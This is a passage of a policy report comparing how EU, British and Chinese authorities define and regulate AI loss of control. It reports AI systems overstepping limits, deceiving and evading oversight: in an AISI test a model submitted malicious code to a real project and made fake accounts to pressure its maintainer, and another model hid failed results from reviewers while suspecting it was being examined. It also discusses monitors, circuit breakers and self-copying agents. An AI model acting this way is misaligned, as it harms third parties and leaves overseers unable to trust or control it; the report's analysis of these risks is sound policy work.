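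This appears to solve a problem with California's law, under which an agent that copied itself and hurt nobody would not trigger a report. But a lawyer for the company might argue that the EU's rules don't require a report either. Under the Code, the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's own, and Article 3 of the Act counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches fundamental-rights obligations or seriously harms property or the environment. A copy that sat idle on a server would meet none of these conditions. The Commission could answer that, under the Code, every measure should be read in light of its purpose, and that listing self-exfiltration would be pointless if it counted only when it caused further damage.

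A larger gap concerns the core of the definition. Suppose Heron ignores two shutdown commands and an engineer unplugs the machine. The company briefly lost one of the three abilities the definition names, but the reporting list doesn't cover ignored shutdown commands. At most, this is a near miss, which may require the company to revisit its framework and its report on Heron, but not within a set number of days.

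### The argument over the mandatory list

The best publicly documented dispute over the list was about fundamental rights. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, said the drafters "seesawed" on what systemic risk should include. Early drafts put infringements of fundamental rights on the core list. The third draft moved them to a second category, which applies only if a provider's own analysis finds such a risk. The drafters explained that general-purpose models have many uses their developers know nothing about, and that the businesses building products on the models should be responsible for those uses.

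Legal critics call this a gap in the Code, and they have a good argument. A model that screens out job applicants with foreign names harms people now, while experts still disagree about whether loss of control will ever happen on a large scale. It seems strange that the Code always requires providers to assess loss of control but requires them to assess discrimination only under certain conditions. The Commission's own press release on the Code, as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, listed risks to fundamental rights before loss of control in its examples of systemic risk.

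The drafters' reason fits loss of control better, although this is an inference from their argument about rights, and they are not known to have said it. A developer cannot foresee every employer who will use its model, but it can test in its own laboratory whether the model deceives testers or copies itself. The reasoning is weaker for cases like Yue's, where much depended on what the user gave the agent access to.

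Companies objected to the Code more broadly. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", TechInformed reported. By signing that chapter, xAI accepted a compulsory test for loss of control.

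The scientists who chaired the drafting wanted the duties to be demanding but to fall on few companies. In a statement published with the chapter, they wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update the threshold. They also wanted the duties to cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This would keep small developers out, but it also strengthens the literal reading in which a risk stops being systemic once it is common.

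Member states approved the Code through the AI Board, where each has a representative. The Board and the Commission both confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

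### Signatures and enforcement

Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories in August 2025. The Commission's running list has 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Many of the other signatories, such as the Italian telecoms company Fastweb, would have to assess loss of control only if they offered a model with systemic risk. No Chinese company is on the list.

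Signing is voluntary, but Meta and the Chinese developers have the same legal duties under the Act as signatories if they sell systemic-risk models in the EU. They must show by other means that they comply. They could in principle use a different definition of loss of control if they persuade the AI Office that it covers the same risk. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi.

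The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, as 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

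The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce those risks, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, as the chairs had asked. The chairs had also wanted 100 people in its AI safety unit, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

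OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before enforcement began. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. OpenAI may still have complied with the Code, because a company could publish first and still report within five days.

On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get "their advanced models under control" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. A recall is a strong sanction against a company that sells a risky model, but it would do little about a model that had already copied itself to servers its developer couldn't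 find.

A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the EU maintains its existing rules are sufficient, but that legal experts question how far its powers extend. The Act gives some grounds for this doubt, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Signatories to the Code, by contrast, are asked to assess risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. An unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory may therefore fall under the voluntary Code but not the Act.

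### Defining a risk whose probability nobody knows

The Act defines risk by the probability of a harm and its severity. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues did not attempt one in their review of the evidence, which they wrote with EU regulators in mind.

Carey supports regulating general-purpose AI models but objects to the whole category of systemic risk. He argues that systemic risk in finance has a documented history, including the 2008 crisis, whereas the systemic risks of general-purpose AI are speculative and diffuse. In his view, the Act uses the term as a stand-in for uncertainty and leaves companies to decide what it covers. He thinks this gives the appearance of regulation without settling whether the risks exist or how far they extend.

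He is right about the delegation. For Heron, the company wrote its own scenarios, set its own tiers and judged for itself whether the result was acceptable. But the risk can still be defined. The Code's definition describes an event, such as engineers being unable to shut Heron down, and people can recognise that event without knowing how often it will happen. Similarly, building codes require fire exits in a new theatre even though nobody has calculated the chance of a fire there.

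The Code also relies less on probability than the Act's definition of risk would suggest. It bases its tiers on what a model can do, and its recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) goes further from probability, citing work arguing that classic probabilistic methods cannot handle loss of control in complex systems that contain AI. The paper borrows a technique from safety engineering that starts with the losses people want to prevent and traces how each control might fail.

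A company has to consider probability when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose the Rotterdam company has a rival in Munich whose model performs exactly as Heron did. The Rotterdam company calls a serious escape "unlikely" and releases its model, while the Munich company calls it "moderately likely" and waits six months. Both estimates are in a format the Code allows, and neither company has a long enough record of past escapes to prove the other wrong. The AI Office can run its own evaluation and order one of them to do more. Until it does so and publishes its reasons, other companies will have little guidance on how unlikely a serious escape must be for the risk to be acceptable.

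## The United Kingdom: from summit host to warnings about human control

Britain hosted the summit that brought the phrase "issues of control" into international use, but British law does not define loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked the technology department how it defined the term and whether other departments used the same definition. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the reply from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there. He said that many experts took the possibility seriously, and he described the research the government was funding, but he did not define the term. By the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" and asking other governments to agree that humans must always control AI.

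### From safety to security

The British government first heard about the risk largely from the companies. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. He recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them", according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That November, at Bletchley Park, he announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that companies' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments had the secret knowledge needed to test for some national security threats.

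At the time, the government defined "safety" broadly as preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether accidental or deliberate, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

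Kyle kept loss of control on the renamed institute's agenda, even though the word "security" suggests human enemies. In a letter about the institute, he cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The change of name therefore seems to have narrowed the work on discrimination more than the work on control.

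Over the following year, officials described the danger in graver but no more precise terms. The head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, warned of autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control", a warning Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted to ministers in a January 2026 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A month earlier, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had stated that unintended behaviour could, in the worst case, lead to "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". It also found that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade control were improving. The House of Lords Library cited that finding but reported agreement among experts that no existing system could undermine human control.

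AISI's phrase describes only the extreme case. Narayan's answer in March was closer to something testable, because he said AISI was studying both the capabilities that could help AI evade control and models' propensity to take misaligned actions. Ministers in Seoul had made the same distinction two years earlier.

### A test that reached a real project

AISI encountered an example itself in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that had internet access and was running without its safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". AISI's October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported no resulting harm.

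AISI's researchers later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, but when they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

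The AI Security Institute (AISI) has used the incident to argue for better monitoring. On 2 December, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) cited the incident, alongside the Hugging Face break-in, as a case of a system not behaving as its developers intended. The paper said that "[a]lignment is not solved" and concluded that people must be able to follow what agents do and reconstruct incidents afterwards. The July test supports that conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about products on sale, which normally have their safeguards on. It also reflects on AISI, whose staff had given the model its route to the outside world.

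### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors described their concerns to Burnham in a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) contains both findings about the present and forecasts that the directors called very uncertain. Press coverage often didn't distinguish between the two.

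According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), they wrote that nobody knows a method "for ensuring that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend". Developers have ways to make models behave better, but even an agent that does as intended 999 times in 1,000 would make ten bad payments a day if a bank used it to make 10,000.

De Zoete and Burnikell added that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Here they are pointing to a lack of evidence rather than predicting failure, but a company that wants to rely on the techniques would have to explain why they should work.

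The other main finding is that AI companies already use AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up the work. Faisal reports two figures, both from the companies. Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares in the company. This figure measures how much AI the researchers use, which may be a poor guide to how much faster they get results.

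The directors also forecast that AI systems could take over more of AI development, and that this development could accelerate while people's ability to monitor the systems weakens. They said they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them if developers stay on the present course. They gave no firm view on whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement, which is the strongest form of recursive self-improvement.

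Some measurements support the forecast about monitoring. AISI reported on 2 December that several properties that make systems easy to monitor were weakening in its tests of unreleased models. In one common monitoring method, a second AI model reads an agent's written reasoning about its next step, which only works while that reasoning reflects what the agent is going to do. Faisal also describes an AISI evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that somebody was examining it.

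Burnham sounded more certain than the passages he read out. He told MPs that the prospect of AI improving itself without people appeared to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, attributed those words to the letter, but in the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), they are Burnham's own, spoken between two quotations. He may have been drawing on other advice, since he had also talked to AISI and company leaders in the preceding days.

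### Burnham's four principles

Burnham was speaking on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees and regularly question the prime minister. He offered four principles to open an international conversation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives them as "guardrails", in nearly the same words:

1. AI "does what we want", and people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in".
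2. Governments and the public hear about the risks, because developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested to MPs that these experts might work inside the companies' laboratories.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, which developers build for science and medicine and keep away from "bad actors".

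Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The four principles are a proposal for what the Compact should cover, and nobody has yet published its text. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

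Much of the urgency came from a different risk, AI-assisted cyberattacks. An attack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. As far as anyone knows, these are examples of misuse, since the AI presumably did what the attackers wanted.

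Burnham's main warning was about recursive self-improvement, and it implies a different meaning of control from the one in the EU's code of practice. Suppose a company lets its models design, train and test their successors, and its engineers approve each step because the results keep improving. The engineers could still direct, modify or shut down every model, so under the EU definition they have not lost control. Burnham would say that they are close to the tipping point, because they no longer fully understand what they are approving. His concern resembles passive loss of control, which the International AI Safety Report moved to a footnote in 2026.

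### "AI does what we want"

As a definition, the first half of Burnham's first principle has the same weakness as the Bletchley wording, because "we" could mean the developer, its customer or the public. "Want" is also ambiguous. If a county council told an agent to cut the cost of school transport, the agent might cancel the buses for disabled pupils. It would have followed the instruction without doing what the council wanted. Two days after Burnham spoke, Faisal paraphrased the principle as AI that "only does what humans instruct", and the agent would meet that description.

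The phrase is also too broad to distinguish loss of control from ordinary failure. For example, a translation program that gets a verb wrong does not do what its user wants. No government could treat every such error as a breach of an international agreement, so an agreement that used the phrase would also need a threshold.

AISI's replay of its July test also showed that Claude Mythos 5 could often recognise an attack as harmful when researchers asked, even though it had attacked in the test. A company could therefore show that its model can identify what people want and still have no assurance that the model will do it.

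The second half of the principle is more useful, because it separates noticing a problem from being able to intervene, and engineers can test both. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) addresses the first with the concept of monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute's researchers can try to measure this by having an agent attempt something forbidden and counting how often the monitors catch it.

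A usable definition would also need to specify the people responsible, the behaviour that counts and a time limit. For example, a rule might require a developer to notice within an hour when one of its agents exceeds its permissions, and to be able to halt every copy it runs within the next hour. These limits are arbitrary, but an inspector could show that a company had failed to meet them. Burnham might fairly reply that he was opening a negotiation and that exact numbers would have caused an argument instead.

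### What Parliament asked for

MPs had been pressing the government on the details for months. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan, by then minister for AI, what companies had to report after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She took no position in her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), but two other committees soon called for legislation.

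The first call came on 14 September from the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals mainly with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee wanted a new oversight body "with teeth" to regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026). Its 20 recommendations included a ban on software that infers people's emotions and a due diligence duty on both developers and the businesses that use their models, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). That duty would also matter for loss of control, since a hospital or bank that buys a model can rarely examine how its developer trained it.

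The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into frontier AI in October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), "We cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control."

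The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. It identifies ten gaps in British rules, the first being that nobody has defined the harms and risk thresholds that society should accept. The committee thought the government should make this decision and be accountable to Parliament for it. At present, AISI can't make a company act when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

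Several other gaps concern the state's power over companies. AISI has no legal right to see a model before release, the government has no power to halt a release, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. The committee also found too little independent checking of safety claims, no requirement to provide evidence of safety before release, and weak protection for whistleblowers. It wanted better ways to hold companies liable for harm, and stronger safeguards before a developer publishes a model that it cannot later withdraw.

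The committee wanted controls on how companies train, contain and internally use models before release. The lack of such controls bears closely on Burnham's warning. If the danger lies in AI building AI, it will arise inside a company's own data centres, perhaps months before any product goes on sale, so a law that applies only at the point of sale would take effect too late. The EU's AI Act has this problem with models that companies use only for research.

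Byrne told Burnham at the Liaison Committee that the four principles echoed his committee's report. The two overlap on incident reporting and independent checks, but the published principles include no legal power for a government to demand access to a model or stop its release. The phrase "step in" could mean action by a regulator with a court order or just by an engineer at the company.

### The bill that has not come

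Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urged the new prime minister to keep that promise. Ritchie conceded that the case for regulation in 2024 had rested on hypothetical capabilities, but argued that those capabilities now existed. In office, ministers made the promise conditional. Narayan said in March that the government would legislate "where needed", on evidence of serious gaps. According to Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill*, a peer who wanted a law covering every sector complained of a "wait-and-see, voluntary" approach.

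The government's position softened slightly in the autumn. On 23 September Narayan (2026) told Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", which neither promised a bill nor ruled one out. Burnham's statement two months later did not mention an AI bill either. He indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026).

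There are practical reasons for that order. Most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, and a British law might lead them to release their models elsewhere first. But Britain would be asking other countries to accept duties it has not imposed at home. The European Commission, by contrast, can point to EU rules that already require companies to assess loss of control and report serious incidents.

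Burnham did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and managed IT providers, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital would therefore have to report a serious attack by an escaped agent. From the government's description of the bill, it is less clear whether the agent's developer would have to report the escape.

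### Critics of the warnings and of the companies

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee judged that "apocalyptic concerns" about AI were exaggerated (IT Pro, *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*). The committee thought the government's view of AI safety was too narrow, and that Britain would fall behind unless it paid more attention to opportunities and nearer risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). It reached this view more than two years before the incidents of July 2026, which fall well short of an apocalypse but make it harder to treat loss of control as a distraction from nearer risks.

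The same peers also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and this criticism has held up better. AISI is especially exposed to this risk because it relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, although it considers the institute highly effective. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

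People also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in her September letter.

At the Liaison Committee, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how it uses AI to keep AI safe, and he asked whether the laboratories would go along with the four principles. Burnham replied that his intervention had come partly from conversations with them, and that some people there had become worried and thought intervention was needed. A letter stating that nobody can ensure a model behaves as intended is awkward for companies that sell models, which suggests that AISI does not simply repeat what they want to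 hear. The government's requests are milder than its warnings, however. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

Krasodomski (2026), of the think tank Chatham House, argued in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take Anthropic's warning seriously but not let it become an excuse to entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with Beijing. The fourth principle lends that concern some support, since Burnham told MPs that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". A rule requiring this would most restrict developers who let anyone download their models, many of them Chinese, and would favour companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders Burnham had spoken to two days earlier. The best argument for such a rule came from Byrne's committee, which had warned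 that downloadable models are difficult to control once released.

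## China: one word for several kinds of lost control

China's president, Xi Jinping, told a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that measures to "forestall loss of control" needed constant refinement and that AI must be "always under human control". Andy Burnham made a similar appeal four months later, asking other governments to agree that humans must always control AI. The excerpts from Xi's speech appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American group that campaigns for international limits on AI.

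The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控). Chinese officials and their advisers use it both for an AI system escaping human direction and for knowledge of nuclear or chemical weapons reaching terrorists. A foreign delegate who hears only the English translation may not know which of the two a Chinese colleague wants to prevent.

### Shikong, kekong and anquan

In everyday Chinese, *shikong* can describe almost anything that has stopped behaving as it should, such as a car skidding on ice. Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of the term, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

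The opposite is *kekong* (可控), "controllable". Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's notice of China's latest AI framework, lists "safe and controllable" among the framework's guiding principles. Officials apply the word to more than machines. The announcement of the previous edition, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, referred to a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable AI development ecosystem". An ecosystem of companies can be controllable even if its models are not. For example, a regulator might be able to close any AI company in the country within a day, even if none of those companies could reliably shut down its own agents.

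*Anquan* (安全) is harder to translate because it means both safety and security. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but a Chinese translation could use *anquan* in both names, which would hide the change.

The ambiguity affects how foreigners interpret Chinese promises. In December 2024 the main Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version called "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project urged caution, noting that 10 of the 17 signatories had also contributed to standards from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful regulator of AI and the internet. Under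 those standards, companies test a chatbot with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which they update every month. The standards list 31 main risks, beginning with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two named no programmes and praised the government's work in preserving minority cultures. The third named some but also promoted the government's work. These answers show that a model can pass an official test of *anquan* that has nothing to do with whether it would resist shutdown, and they provide little evidence on that question.

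Official warnings about agents use "safety" just as broadly. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, became so popular in China that developers began charging people to install it. Lingua Sinica's newsletter *WeChat's OpenClaw Scales the Great Firewall* reports that a technical branch of the CAC warned of the agent's "safety risks", and notes that official Chinese usage of "safety" includes control over the flow of information. An agent could therefore fail on *anquan* by deleting its owner's emails, bringing up a banned topic, or installing malware disguised as a useful tool. Shiv Nadar University's *Raising a Lobster* reports that attackers had already planted such malware in OpenClaw's public marketplace. Of these failures, only deleting the emails resembles what AI researchers call loss of control.

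### Who wrote Framework 2.0, and what force it has

China's most discussed official text on the subject is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of 15 September 2025. Two organisations under the CAC released it (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*): TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, and CNCERT-CC, the national emergency response centre for computer security. The framework's acknowledgements also name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei.

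The official announcement calls the framework a "technical document", and a company can ignore it without breaking the law. The framework matters because of the standards that may follow. TC260 released the first edition in September 2024 and had a draft plan for the necessary standards four months later. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary guidance of America's standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster.

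The second edition covers nearly thirty risks, including invented answers, lost jobs, emotional dependence on chatbots and data centres' electricity use. It also introduces five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists for European standards experts. The level depends on how intelligent a system is, what it is used for and how many people use it. These factors work well for a chatbot with a hundred million users but may work badly for loss of control, because an unreleased model in a laboratory has no customers and no settled use. Such a model could score low on two of the three factors shortly before copying itself to an outside server.

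### AI that competes with humanity

The first edition already mentioned an extreme scenario in which AI develops self-awareness beyond human control. The second uses general rather than technical language to describe what might happen. In a passage quoted by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, an article for the state-run China Daily, it states that sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence cannot be ruled out. A system might then acquire outside resources, replicate itself, develop self-awareness and seek external power, creating a risk of AI "vying with humanity for control".

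Self-replication and power-seeking also appear in the EU's code of practice, and a laboratory can test for at least the first. The code uses the term "self-reasoning" rather than self-awareness, and testers can look for signs of self-reasoning in what a model writes. Nobody has an agreed test for self-awareness in a fuller sense. It seems unnecessary for the danger, since computer worms have spread across the world without being aware of anything. A regulator who waited for proof of self-awareness before declaring a case of *shikong* would probably act too late.

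The scenario is also far more extreme than the EU's definition requires. An engineer who spends an afternoon unable to shut down a model has lost control under that definition, even if the model is not competing with humanity. The Chinese text does not state how many of the steps must occur before the risk is present, or how officials would recognise a "leap" while it was happening.

A more practical part of the framework, an appendix on trustworthy AI, begins with human control. It calls for a control system at critical stages so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". This principle covers some cases in which no machine resists human control. For example, a hospital would violate it by letting software discharge patients without a doctor's approval, but would comply, at least on paper, if doctors approved every discharge without reading it.

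The drafters also added a governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the new approach a "major leap" because the aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. His commentary appeared on the CAC's own website, so the regulator presumably had no serious objection to it. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that the framework also calls for more consensus on working together to address loss of control.

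### When the thing out of control is knowledge

Jiang reports that elsewhere the drafters apply "loss of control" to expertise in weapons, including missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological arms. They reason that developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include the foundations of weapons science, and that some systems can also look up documents before they answer. An extremist could use such a system to learn how to make a weapon, which would weaken existing weapons controls.

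In this case the AI may be working perfectly. It answers the question it was asked, and its developer can still direct, modify or shut it down. But governments that restrict weapons knowledge lose control of that knowledge. Most Western writers would call this misuse, and the EU's code lists such weapons and loss of control as two separate risks. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, discussed them together, giving the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI that evolves uncontrollable behaviour as two examples of existential risk.

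It makes sense to discuss weapons misuse and escaped AI agents together because both could kill a great many people, but they need different remedies. For weapons, the framework asks developers to exclude sensitive material from training data. Removing every document on nerve agents could still leave a model able to copy itself, because that ability comes from ordinary programming knowledge. If two governments agreed to exchange warnings about *shikong*, one might send a list of dangerous chemistry answers while the other expected reports of escaped AI agents.

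Models that anyone can download make both risks harder to manage. Sheehan and Singer call Framework 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from such models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. The framework warns that these models will make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". It proposes stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to the next, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. An assessment would probably not stop a criminal who already has a copy.

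### Circuit breakers and one-click control

For AI that escapes its operators, the framework suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" in "extreme situations". Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, had already told the Security Council in 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

The two devices could work differently. Suppose a power company lets an agent balance the supply on its grid. A circuit breaker could automatically cut the agent's access if it sends more than 50 switching commands in a minute or tries to change its own permissions. One-click control would give the engineer on duty a button that stops every copy of the agent at once.

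A circuit breaker reacts only to behaviour that its designers anticipated. The engineer will press the button only if something looks wrong, and an agent that deceives its operators may hide any sign of trouble. If the agent has already copied itself to servers outside the company, neither device will stop the copies. The company must also keep running the grid after it stops the agent, so it needs staff who still know how to balance supply by hand. Framework 2.0 also recommends keeping earlier versions of a system available, which would help if the latest update caused the fault.

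### Human control and Party control

The appendix reserves the final decision for "humans", which could mean the user, the developer, a regulator or the leadership of the Communist Party. Sheehan and Singer write that one of the Party's fears is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". This inference is natural in a state where the Party has the last word over companies, courts and regulators, since an AI system that no human could direct would also be outside the Party's control.

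Other writers think political control is more central to the policy as a whole. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, title their introduction "From AI safety to political control". Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Party's control over information is embedded in Chinese models and spreads abroad with them. She adds that China's proposals for global governance emphasise sovereignty and state control and give little attention to anyone outside government.

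Several pieces of evidence suggest that "human control" means more than Party control. Wang Yingchun wrote that the framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, the last of which goes well beyond keeping the Party in power. China is also preparing rules that would protect users' authority over what AI agents do, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). An office worker who can stop an agent from sending an email gains some control without obviously giving the Party any. Colville reports that Matt Sheehan argues the vague official meaning of AI *anquan* has started to include international concerns about existential risk. Colville accepts that dialogue on such risks is worthwhile, but he thinks the Party's goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do.

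The disagreement may hardly matter in an emergency, because a stop button works no matter who presses it. It matters much more when the people involved want different things from the model. For example, a student in Chengdu might ask a chatbot about Taiwan's transition to democracy and get an accurate history. If she is satisfied and the developer can still retrain the model, nobody has lost control in the EU's sense, but a Chinese censor might still call the model uncontrolled. One of the chatbots Colville tested avoided that objection by replying that Taiwan had no "democratization process".

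A treaty that only required governments to keep AI "under human control" would therefore give Beijing some support for censoring models. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring specific abilities, such as being able to shut a system down, instead of control in general.

### Xi's speeches and a new organisation

Chinese officials warned about loss of control well before Xi appears to have raised it himself. In the same 2023 briefing, Zhang compared AI to a "runaway wild horse". Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious threat that people ignore. *Technological trade-offs*, an article from April 2026, reports that Xi raised a possible technical loss of control over frontier AI in a speech early that year, "perhaps for the first time". He mentioned it among several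 security problems, including data theft.

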